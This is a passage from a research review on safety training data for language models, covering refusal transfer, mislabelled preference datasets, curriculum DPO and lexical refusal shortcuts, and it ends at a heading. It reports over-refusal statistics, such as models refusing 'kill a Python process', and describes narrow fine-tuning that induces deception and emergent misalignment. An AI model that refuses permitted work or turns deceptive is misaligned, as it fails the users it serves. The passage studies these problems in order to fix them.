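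López-Ávila and colleagues also quote results for ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trains the same model on harmful prompts from many categories. The resulting model's unsafe rates average 5.6 percent across the three collections, and its false refusal rate on XSTest is only 1.2 percent. With ThinkSafe as the broad model, the rough transfer share is about 0.28 to 0.39 for the political training with harmless examples and 1.26 for refusals alone. A share well above 1 is a reason to check for over-refusal. The comparison is loose because the two sets of results may come from different prompt subsets or settings, but the untrained model's scores were almost identical in both.

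Some of the lost improvement may have been real transfer rather than general refusal. Training on harmless examples penalized the model for moving away from its original answers, which could also have brought back some of its original answers to harmful requests. The practical result for a developer is much the same either way, because no mixture in the table combined a very low unsafe rate with few false refusals.

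The boundary examples had a more local effect. The researchers built them in pairs that share a topic but differ in what the user wants. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out a 2020 refugee policy. The other asks the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many developers would allow the second request, and the researchers treat the line between the two as a choice for whoever deploys the model.

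A separate run, with refusals from a single generation attempt, measured the effect of boundary examples, which are the harmless halves of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On 1,539 new pairs, the model trained without boundary examples wrongly refused 32.9 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding about 5,000 boundary examples reduced this to 4.2 percent, but refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9 to 87.7 percent. The model therefore answered about 440 more harmless prompts and failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

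The same kind of data also worked on a second model, DeepSeek's R1-trained version of Qwen. False refusals at the political boundary fell from 82.0 to 28.7 percent, and correct refusals fell from 85.3 to 81.0 percent.

The boundary examples had almost no effect outside politics. For Qwen3-8B, adding them to a mixture that already had general harmless examples left false refusals on XSTest at 13.2 percent and barely changed the unsafe rate on the broad collections. The tendency to refuse had spread from politics to unrelated topics, but the distinction between explaining and persuading had not. If this holds more widely, a developer who adds refusals in one category will need harmless examples from other categories too.

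The general harmless examples worked better when the model itself wrote the answers. In a more closely matched comparison after four passes, replacing another source's answers with the model's own checked answers cut false refusals on XSTest from 15.2 to 5.2 percent but modestly increased unsafe responses. Another set of almost 12,000 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about competitive games, also reduced false refusals. The paper is inconsistent about how this last set affected the unsafe rate.

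These results cover one topic and come mostly from one model, and the researchers repeated only a few runs. The repeats differed by up to 8 points on XSTest, which is small compared with a rise from 2 to 74 percent but large enough to make some comparisons between mixtures uncertain.

### Narrow training that makes a model worse

Harmful behavior can spread from narrow training as well. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful responses to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues measured this effect in eight open models, each trained on 13 narrow datasets, many of them containing wrong advice in a single field. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data and measured each behavior's increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. On average, this fraction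 was 0.429 for deception and 0.042 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Deception's figure is inflated because deception was already common before training, but in percentage points the increases were still about 21 and 5. The average increase varied even more between models than between behaviors, from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, whose unusual architecture may have limited the effect of the training.

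The spread also depends on what the test asks the model to do. After training on wrong career advice, a model in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) generally went wrong most often on questions about safety and harm. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks, so a model trained to be a bad tutor in one subject tended to be a bad tutor in others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores between questions from how the model represented the questions internally before the narrow training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, and that stopping earlier could often prevent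 it. Training on the most closely related subject does not always do the most damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, by Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), a coding model lost more of its ability to refuse malicious-code requests after training on general harmful requests than after training on harmful code.

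## Preference data audited against the harms that remain

Most researchers start safety training from public collections of preference pairs that cover many kinds of harm, with thousands of pairs about some and only a hundred or so about others. Comparing the number of pairs in each category with the harmful responses that remain after training can show whether the model is still weak in the categories that had few pairs. Kumar and colleagues published both sets of figures for their three models. They first had to discard most of the data because the labels often didn't indicate which response was safe.

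### What the labels record

The pairs came from two datasets, with 43,452 from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each response as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2 percent of the chosen responses (the ones marked as better) were classified as unsafe, and in HH-RLHF, 87.2 percent of the rejected responses were classified as safe.

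The researchers kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. That share is the first row below, and the other rows follow from the published percentages by subtraction:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | HH-RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9 | 4.8 |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8 | 85.4 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3 | 1.8 |

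In most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, both responses are harmful and the safety label marks the less harmful one. Only about 0.3 percent of pairs mark an unsafe response as better than a safe one. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless describe the dataset's safety labels as effectively inverted. In their example, a user asks how to hide a license plate and steal gas, and the chosen response helps while the rejected one doesn't.

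Such pairs are a problem for DPO because it uses only the comparison. For each pair, it tracks how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen response:

shift = log(π(chosen) ÷ π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) ÷ π_ref(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π_ref is the probability that the reference model gives to it. The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. Training minimizes −log σ(β × shift), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1 in this experiment. The formula does not depend on whether the chosen response is safe. If both responses explain how to build a weapon and the chosen one leaves out a step, training can reduce the loss by making the incomplete instructions more likely.

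In HH-RLHF, the most common kind of pair has two safe responses, because most of the dataset was collected for helpfulness. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) puts the share of these conversations at about 73 percent, and many of them are about food. Both answers to a question about oregano are safe, so these pairs aren't mislabelled, but a model learns nothing about safety from them. It does learn the wrong lesson from the roughly 900 pairs in the last row.

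Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 chosen responses from the other part of HH-RLHF. For that part, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful responses and marked the more harmful of two. Only 11.8 percent of the chosen responses refused or explained the harm, as a developer would want. Another 44.5 percent were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7 percent were harmful.

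If 43.7 percent of the chosen responses in that part are harmful, they alone make up about 12 percent of all chosen responses in HH-RLHF, nearly twice the 6.6 percent that Kumar and colleagues found. They used only single-turn conversations, limited their definition of harm to four areas, and relied on a judge that missed harm more often than it raised false alarms. Some harmful responses have therefore probably survived in the cleaned data as examples of good behavior. Some useless responses have probably survived too, since a response that merely repeats the question is safe.

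### Category share and remaining harm

Of the pairs that passed the filter, 6,962 came from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from HH-RLHF. Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 of them to train each of three models: Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Before training, these models gave harmful responses to between 73 and 94 percent of the prompts in each test collection. GPT-4o-mini also sorted the training and test prompts into 11 harm categories and a leftover class. The last two columns show the harmful response rates after standard DPO and after the researchers' own method, which uses the same pairs:

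| Category | Share of training prompts (%) | Standard DPO (% harmful) | Curriculum method (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 21.6 | 2.6 |
| Physical harm | 12.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| Privacy violation | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 32.6 | 8.2 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 36.2 | 4.5 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
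| Adult sexual content | 2.1 | 19.3 | 9.3 |
| Political campaigning | 1.7 | 43.5 | 15.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3 | 42.3 | 18.7 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6 | 51.8 | 32.1 |

Kumar and colleagues don't report how closely share and remaining harm go together, but a rank correlation is easy to calculate from their table. Rank the 11 named categories by share, largest first, and again by remaining harm under standard DPO, lowest first. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and a value near 0 that they were unrelated. If d is the difference between a category's two ranks and n is the number of categories:

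ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 145.5 ÷ (11 × 120) ≈ 0.34

Malware and adult sexual content tie on share, so both rank 7.5. A correlation of 0.34 over 11 categories could easily arise by chance. But child sexual abuse contributes 100 of the 145.5 in summed squared rank differences, because it ranks last by share and first by safety. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.78, which would arise by chance less than one time in fifty.

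It's risky to drop a category after seeing that it doesn't fit the pattern, but there are some grounds for doing so here. The published table has no rates from before training, so the models may have refused requests about child sexual abuse all along. The category also has only about two dozen test prompts.

By the same reasoning, political campaigning and unqualified advice should be excluded, since the filter's policy doesn't plainly cover them. The correlation for the remaining eight categories is about 0.60, which could again be due to chance. Larger categories probably did end up safer, but the table can't show how strong the tendency is.

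A broad category's share of the preference data can also overstate how well the data covers the requests in it. Illegal activity had a similar share to hate but did much worse. The category ranges from stealing gas to corporate espionage, and after standard DPO, LLaMA still wrote a plan for stealing a company's secrets and selling them to a competitor. Hundreds of pairs about petty theft may do little to prevent a response like that, particularly as the test prompts were, overall, easy to tell apart from the training prompts.

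A small share can still mean more than a few examples. Fraud's 2.5 percent is about 270 pairs in the cleaned set, compared with roughly 100 for child sexual abuse.

The filter may have shrunk some categories. It dropped every pair whose rejected response broke none of its rules, so it probably removed any pair in which the worse response was a misleading campaign message. Kumar and colleagues report category shares only for the cleaned set, so it isn't clear how much of the imbalance existed before filtering.

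### The same pairs in a different order

Standard DPO draws pairs at random and keeps the same reference model throughout. Staged-Competence, the easy-to-hard method that Kumar and colleagues propose, is a form of curriculum learning with four steps:

1. The untrained model writes its own response to each prompt. A small encoder turns this response and the two in the pair into vectors, and the difficulty margin is the similarity between the model's response and the safe one minus its similarity to the unsafe one. If the similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. A negative margin means that the model's own response is closer to the unsafe one.
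2. The researchers sort all the pairs from the highest margin to the lowest and split them into three equal groups. Each group has its own training stage.
3. Within a stage, training starts with the easiest pairs and gradually admits harder ones. The share of the group in use grows roughly with the square root of the time elapsed, so half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage and about 71 percent at the halfway point.
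4. At the end of a stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

The last step changes how strongly each pair affects the model. In DPO, the size of an update is proportional to σ(−β × shift). This factor is 0.5 when the shift is zero and falls to about 0.12 when the shift reaches 20, so a pair has less effect as the model learns it. When the trained model becomes the new reference, the shift returns to zero for every pair and the factor returns to 0.5. Resetting the reference also removes the penalty for the distance the model has already moved.

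Averaged over the models and test collections, the harmful response rate fell from 23.5 percent under standard DPO to 9.9 percent under the new method. Both methods trained on each preference pair five times, except that Yi had slightly less training under the new method. In the categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts, the rate fell from 29.7 to 7.5 percent, and in the rest it fell from 16.5 to 4.4 percent.

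Kumar and colleagues point out that the gain was largest where coverage was thinnest. Harm fell by 22.2 percentage points in the thinly covered categories, where there was also more harm to remove, and by 12.1 points in the better-covered ones. Proportionally, the reductions were almost the same, at 75 and 73 percent. The better-covered group includes the leftover class, which improved least. Without that class, the group's rate fell from about 13.8 to 2.3 percent, a reduction of 84 percent.

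The rank correlation between share and safety was no weaker after the curriculum, at about 0.39 for all the named categories and 0.86 without child sexual abuse. The new method seems to have made the models safer in general, but the thinly covered categories still tended to be less safe. This is still a large improvement for a developer, and it didn't come from refusing everything, since false refusals on XSTest stayed between 0 and about 1 percent. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one to three points.

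Kumar and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard in a single stage brought the average harmful response rate down to 19.3 percent. Using three stages, with a new reference model for each but random order within them, gave 19.1 percent. Growing the pool gradually, with one stage and a fixed reference model, gave 13.9 percent, so the growing pool accounts for much of the gain.

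The results depended heavily on the model, however. Qwen's rate fell by 24.8 points, while LLaMA's and Yi's fell by about 8 points each. The category rates pool all three models, so Qwen strongly influences them.

A developer who checked only held-out pairs from the same dataset would have missed most of this. On those pairs, the models preferred the safe response about 86 percent of the time after standard DPO and 88 percent after the curriculum, a far smaller difference than in the harmful response rates.

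A wide gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe responses is not a reliable sign of safety either. The curriculum widened the gap to about two and a half times its size under standard DPO, and the researchers suggest that the extra confidence may explain the improvement. But *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a wider gap accompanied worse results. The experiment split a dataset by how unevenly a model comprehended the two responses in each pair, keeping the ratio of safe to unsafe data the same in both halves. Training on the uneven half produced the wider gap, which the paper interprets as overfitting that harms safety.

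### More pairs or better ones

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, another public dataset. They used about four times as much data, but the models were much less safe. Under standard DPO, harmful response rates averaged 72.2 percent for LLaMA and 58.5 percent for Qwen, compared with about 22 and 38 percent with the smaller dataset. The trained models also chose the right response in only 61 to 63 percent of held-out pairs. The researchers suspect that BeaverTails' labels are noisier.

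The extra pairs were less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made them by matching each safe response to a prompt with each unsafe response to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt. The dataset therefore has only 4,617 different prompts. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, these figures make it hard to recommend more pairs without first checking what is in them.

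The best direct test of category balance comes from Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained Llama 2 7B on the mixture. These were single safe responses, not preference pairs. In one condition they drew the safety examples at random, and in another they drew equal numbers from each harm category. Harmfulness scores run from 0 to 4, with lower scores safer:

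| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal numbers per category | Equal numbers, clear refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With no safety examples, the score was 2.37. At 150 examples, balancing the categories helped somewhat, and using only clear refusals helped further. By 500, the advantage had almost disappeared, probably because a random sample of that size contains enough examples from most categories. Increasing the number of random examples from 150 to 500 helped far more than balancing them. But these scores average over all the test categories, so balancing could have helped a rare category without changing the average much.

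Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used a more extensive selection process to build a small dataset. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, sorted them into eight categories and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then generated reasoning and an answer for each request, guided by a written policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three.

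To reach 1,000 examples, Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the one with the highest score, recalculating the scores after each removal. They calculated the score by multiplying the source's share of the data by the category's share. An example from a source with 20 percent of the data and a category with 30 percent scores 0.06, so it is removed before one that scores 0.03. Examples whose source or category was rarer than average scored zero and were kept.

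This protects rare categories from further cuts, but it can't restore examples the quality filter has already removed, and it doesn't make the categories equal.

Training on the 1,000 examples raised the safety score of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from 45.4 to 93.3 percent, averaged over four test collections. Its reasoning score fell from 60.4 to 57.4. Wang and colleagues credit the written reasoning and the strict quality filter for most of the success. The result is good evidence that a small dataset can be enough, but weaker evidence that balancing the categories helps.

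### Categories that the data leaves out

An audit will miss any category of harm that isn't on its list. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations that NVIDIA built to train guard models, which check the messages going into and out of a chatbot. The dataset began with 12 main categories, including hate, violence, weapons and self-harm. When none of them fitted, annotators could describe the harm in their own words, and the researchers grouped these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud, malware, unauthorized advice and political misinformation.

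These additions overlap heavily with the categories where Kumar and colleagues' models did worst. Perhaps people who write harmful prompts think first of slurs and violence, while deception and bad advice come up less often or are harder to recognize. The overlap doesn't prove this, but a developer who starts from a short list of obvious harms could easily miss the same categories.

Adding the new categories to the guard model's instructions raised its average accuracy score from 0.787 to 0.803, where 1 is perfect. The training conversations and their safe and unsafe labels did not change. The new categories still have few examples. Ghosh and colleagues say they are also collecting more data on threats and on sexual content involving minors, two of the original 12 categories.

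Von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected 8,650 refusals from public training datasets for *Cannot or Should Not?* and found none about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies may well cover these weapons in private data, but a researcher who relies on public refusals would have no examples about them to train on.

Counting by category alone can also hide gaps between languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* covers 20 datasets with material in Hausa, Swahili or French. The researchers found no Hausa or Swahili examples by native speakers about self-harm or sexual content. A dataset can therefore list many languages and contain plenty of examples about self-harm without having any originally written in Swahili.

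Translation fills such gaps only if it is good enough. One project used the same translation and checking process for Swahili and Hausa, but only the Swahili material met the project's quality threshold.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the form of the output also affects refusal in models that can mark a place in an image. A user might ask which part of a room would be best for taking drugs unnoticed. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78 percent of a set of such requests when it had to answer in words, but only 9.7 percent when it had to draw a box around the place.

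The researchers then trained it on 120 refusals, mixed with about 2,900 examples of harmless requests and ordinary image tasks. The refusal rate on requests for a box rose to 96.5 percent, and the lowest rate in any of the 15 harm categories was 93.8 percent. Only 70 of the training refusals concerned these direct harms, fewer than five per category on average.

The most likely reason for such an even result is that the model had already learned to refuse in words and only needed to extend this to requests for boxes. Kumar and colleagues started from models without their safety training, so those models had more to learn from each pair. In another test by Shayegani and colleagues, the safety examples included only requests for answers in words. The model then refused 1.8 percent of the requests for a box, even though it had seen the same kinds of harm in training. The safety data lacked examples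 in that output format, which a table of harm categories would not have shown.

The improvement was less even on a set of robot-safety requests that the researchers had kept out of the training data. The trained model refused 97.2 percent of requests to harm people, but 59.0 percent of those to harm the robot and 64.0 percent of those to damage property. Adding a second kind of harm to the training data didn't always help. A model trained only on direct harms refused 82.9 percent of the robot-safety requests for a box, while one trained on direct harms and social bias refused 68.9 percent. This drop shows that wider coverage doesn't guarantee a better result on every new harm, but with 164 requests and a single run for each mixture, it is no reason to leave out the bias examples.

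### What to check before training

A developer should check the labels before counting the pairs in each category, because the counts are of little use if most of the pairs can't teach safety. Each response should be judged on its own, under the rules the finished model has to follow, and people should check a sample from every category.

Pairs with two harmful responses are often worth repairing. Kumar and colleagues discarded about 35,600 of them from PKU-SafeRLHF, more than three times as many as they kept in total. A newly written safe response would make each pair usable and keep the difficult prompts that a filter tends to remove. López-Ávila and colleagues did something similar when they retried the political prompts for which their model had failed to write a refusal.

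The next step is to recount each category after filtering, reporting the number of distinct prompts as well as the percentage. Broad categories such as illegal activity need a finer breakdown, and each language and output format needs its own count.

These counts will never be exact. When von Recum and colleagues had four people classify the same 501 refusals, all four agreed on a single category for only 27 percent of them. The researchers had deliberately chosen varied and unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary data should be higher, but a difference of a percentage point or two between small categories may still come from the labelling.

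Wording needs a separate check, because a model can learn to refuse particular words instead of harmful requests. The harmlessness prompts in HH-RLHF contain many slurs and crime-related words, and their vocabulary is very different from that of the helpfulness prompts. Chehbouni and colleagues also found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts. Small models trained on the full dataset refused harmless requests about some demographic groups more often than about others. A developer can look for words that appear mostly in harmful prompts, then add harmless prompts that use them and harmful prompts that don't.

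Difficulty is also easy to check by category, since the difficulty margin needs only a small encoder and one response from the untrained model. If most fraud pairs have high margins, the model's own responses are already close to the safe ones, and more pairs like them will probably add little. Low margins would be a reason to inspect the pairs, because a wrong label can also make a pair appear difficult.

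Only retraining on different data can show whether thin coverage caused a weak result. For example, one could replace 500 of the hate pairs with 500 new fraud pairs of similar difficulty and keep the training method the same. If, over several runs, the rate of harmful responses then fell much more for fraud than for other thinly covered categories, the shortage of fraud examples would be the likely cause. The rate for hate would show whether removing the 500 pairs had made the model less safe in that category.

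## Paired prompts that separate wording from meaning

A model that has only learned to refuse prompts containing words like "stab" or "shoot" can still score well on violence tests, because ordinary test prompts contain the same words as the training prompts. Researchers write prompts in pairs to find out whether a model has learned more than these words.

Some pairs use the same key words with opposite intent. For example, "How much rat poison would kill my neighbour's dog?" and "My dog ate rat poison, could it kill him?" both contain "poison" and "kill". A model that responds to their meaning declines the first and answers the second, while a model that responds to those two words declines both.

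Other pairs keep the intent and change a single word. A model that responds to meaning should treat the two versions alike, so a difference in its responses suggests that the word caused it. Studies of bias use the same approach when they name a person's race in only one version of a prompt.

### XSTest and the lexical explanation

In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, then edited them as little as possible to make 200 harmful counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, complied fully with none of the harmful questions, but it fully refused 38 percent of the harmless ones and partly refused another 21.6 percent. It did worst on harmless questions set in a safe context such as a game or a film, fully refusing 24 of 25.

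Röttger and colleagues call the likely cause lexical overfitting. Words like "killing" had probably appeared mostly in harmful requests during Llama 2's safety training, so these words alone became enough to trigger a refusal. The researchers couldn't check this because Meta had not published the training data. The explanation fits some refusals better than others. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4 percent of the harmless questions, and most of those were requests for private details of fictional characters, where OpenAI may have preferred to be strict.

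Tests like XSTest have become too easy for current models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six models, given prompts from ten public test sets, refused very few of the harmless prompts in the older tests of over-refusal. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to fix the kinds of mistakes it tests for.

### The same vocabulary with the opposite intent

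In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model standard safety training by reinforcement learning. They then generated a harmless partner for each of 150 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, keeping the sensitive words but changing the request to a legitimate one, such as help defending a computer system.

| Training | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless partners refused |
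|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.67% (148 of 150) | 94.67% (142 of 150) |
| DeShortcut-Align | 98.00% (147 of 150) | 32.67% (49 of 150) |

The standard model could barely tell a harmful request from a harmless one with the same vocabulary. Testing only the harmful prompts would have made it look almost perfect. It still solved 91.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems, so it hadn't learned to refuse everything, which is the problem that complicates studies of transfer.

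The refusal figure slightly overstates refusals, because Liu and colleagues also counted answers with unnecessary safety warnings. The partner prompts also share topics with the originals, as well as words. A prompt about attacking a network becomes one about protecting it, so a model that refused all prompts about hacking would do as badly as one that refused all prompts containing the word "exploit".

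The remedy starts by finding the words that matter most to the model. Liu and colleagues take a harmful prompt that the model refuses, hide one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and measure how much this changes the probability of the refusal:

sensitivity = | average log-probability of the refusal with the token hidden − average log-probability with the full prompt |

Each average covers the tokens of the refusal. If hiding "exploit" moves the average from −0.1 to −0.6, that token's sensitivity is 0.5, whereas "please" scores 0.02 if hiding it moves the average only to −0.12. The researchers keep the most sensitive tokens, up to 15 and never more than half the prompt. GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that uses them.

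For the seven-billion-parameter model, the training set combined 400 harmful prompts with 220 of these harmless ones. An automated judge rewarded the model for refusing the harmful prompts and giving real help with the harmless ones, so the model could no longer score well by refusing whenever a prompt contained a particular word. The method also has a component that makes refusals less dependent on chat formatting, but the harmless prompts account for the drop in over-refusal. The average false refusal rate on three public test sets was 74 percent under standard training, 70 percent with the method but without the harmless prompts, and 31 percent with the full method.

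Those public test sets are a better guide to the benefit than the 150 pairs, because Liu and colleagues made the harmless prompts in the pairs by the same procedure as the training prompts. False refusals fell from 70 to 29 percent on XSTest and from 94 to 47 percent on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that often draw refusals. This is a large improvement, but before any safety training the model refused none of the XSTest prompts and only 4 percent of the FalseReject prompts. The average rate of safe handling on three collections of harmful prompts fell from 99.9 to 97.1 percent.

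Choosing the words carefully mattered less than the method's design suggests. With supervised training, the average false refusal rate was 48.7 percent without harmless partners, 28.0 percent with partners built around the most sensitive words, and 35.3 percent with partners built around random words from the same prompts. Random words therefore gave almost two-thirds of the reduction, although they lowered safe handling by about ten points, compared with about four for the sensitive words. Much of the reduction may come just from training on harmless requests about the same subjects.

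### Harmless fragments of harmful prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of a training prompt that asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The harmless version is a request to access the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. Training links refusal to the cabinet and the office as well as to the theft.

To test this, the researchers trained an uncensored version of Llama 3 on harmful prompts with refusals, together with harmless instructions that counted four times as heavily. They then tried the harmless fragments on it, as well as three sets of paraphrases that moved progressively further away:

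| Harmless request | Refused before training (%) | Refused after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The fragment itself | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Same content, reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| One detail may be dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 |
| Any details may be dropped | 2.0 | 45.4 |

Rewording the fragment made almost no difference, which is evidence against a purely lexical explanation. The model seems to have reacted more to the situation, including the filing cabinet, than to the exact phrasing. However, the reworded versions keep most of the nouns, so the experiment can't fully separate vocabulary from subject. In either case, the model refused because of something unrelated to the harm.

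The proposed fix is to train on the fragments themselves, paired with helpful answers. The researchers compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from a public dataset called Alpaca:

| Test (Llama 3, percent) | Before training | With general instructions | With matched fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| Harmless but harmful-sounding requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
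| School mathematics problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The last row shows the drawback of the fix. The drawback was larger under reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model didn't refuse rose from 8.2 to 25.3 percent, while refusals of harmful-sounding but harmless requests fell from 98.5 to 57.1 percent. The paper claims that the fix brings over-refusal below its level before training, but this supervised model's over-refusal rates are higher than before training on all five tests of harmless requests.

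I also suspect that the comparison overstates how much the fix helps. A model just trained on 22,000 ordinary instructions shouldn't refuse 96 percent of school mathematics problems, so something besides a lack of matched examples probably went wrong in that run. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can produce miscounts.

The fragments had to stay very close to the harmful prompts to be useful. When the researchers trained on the paraphrases with one detail dropped, refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21.1 to 54.6 percent, and the share of harmful requests that got past the model fell from 8.0 to 3.5 percent. A developer can't expect general-purpose harmless data to have the same effect as the fragments.

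The training responses can also encourage the shortcut. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, kept the training prompts the same and changed only the responses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless questions after training on a stock refusal followed by reasons, and 71 percent after training on the reasons alone. Compliance with harmful prompts stayed at 2 percent on one set and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another.

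When the reasons named the act, such as counterfeiting money, the model answered 80 percent of harmless questions, compared with 66 percent when the reasons referred to "this kind of behavior". A stock refusal fits every harmful prompt, so the model can learn to give it in response to any feature those prompts share, whereas an explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal fits only some of them. If that is what happened, part of the over-refusal came from repetitive responses, and covering more kinds of harm would not have removed it.

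Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Mood Matters* that refusal depends partly on the form of a sentence, and that more varied training data reduces this dependence.

### One word changed

Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, started with 75 requests for film and television recommendations, each with a note that the user is a teenager. They replaced one word or phrase in each, so that a request for "engaging" series became a request for "explicit", "naughty" or "vulgar" ones. A response failed if it was unsuitable for a teenager, for instance because it recommended an R-rated film. These are the failure rates in percent:

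| Model | Original | "Explicit" | "Naughty" | "Vulgar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.7 | 74.7 | 56.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 12B | 85.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.0 | 46.7 | 22.7 | 46.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.7 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3 | 90.7 | 93.3 | 100.0 |

Most of the models were more likely to consider the user's age when the request included a word such as "explicit" or "vulgar", although a series described as "engaging" can be just as unsuitable for a 14-year-old. Chance could explain the changes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the effect of "vulgar" on GPT-5.4 mini. Gemini did worse with these words and mostly recommended what the teenager had asked for.

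These pairs don't hold the intent completely fixed, since someone who asks for explicit films wants something different from someone who asks for good ones. As Misra and colleagues acknowledge, the models may partly have been responding to a more serious request. The response has to meet the same standard in both cases. The scoring also favors refusals, because a refusal always passes, while a list of recommendations fails if a single title is for adults.

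The paper's larger gaps, of 14.7 to 80.0 points, come from comparing the media requests with 43 different requests about subjects like drugs and sex. The two sets of requests aren't paired, so these gaps are much weaker evidence about wording.

Misra and colleagues then looked for the effect inside two of the smaller models using activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. They ran each model on the "explicit" version of a prompt and saved its internal state at that word after a given layer. They then ran the original version, replaced the state at "engaging" with the saved one, and let the model finish. A response typical of the "explicit" version would mean that the state at that word, in that layer, still carried the difference between the two versions. They did this in both directions, layer by layer, for the 51 pairs whose tokens lined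 up exactly.

The swaps changed the failure rate in the early layers but had no effect by the middle layers. Misra and colleagues associate early layers with processing words and local meaning, and conclude that child-safety behavior may rest partly on such associations. I find this less convincing than the behavioral results. The effect of a changed word has to start at that word before later layers pass it to other parts of the prompt, so a model that represented the full meaning of the request could show the same pattern. In one of the same models, *Which Words a Model Fears* found that the internal change at an added word barely predicts refusal, while the change at the end of the prompt, in later layers, predicts it much better.

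That study also contains a cleaner behavioral test, because the added word had no role in the request. The researchers took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their models had answered and added an unrelated harm word to the end of each. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model.

Words had a similar effect on harmless requests. Ten of the words with the strongest effect were added to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. They raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In nearly all those refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

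### Why some categories look well learned

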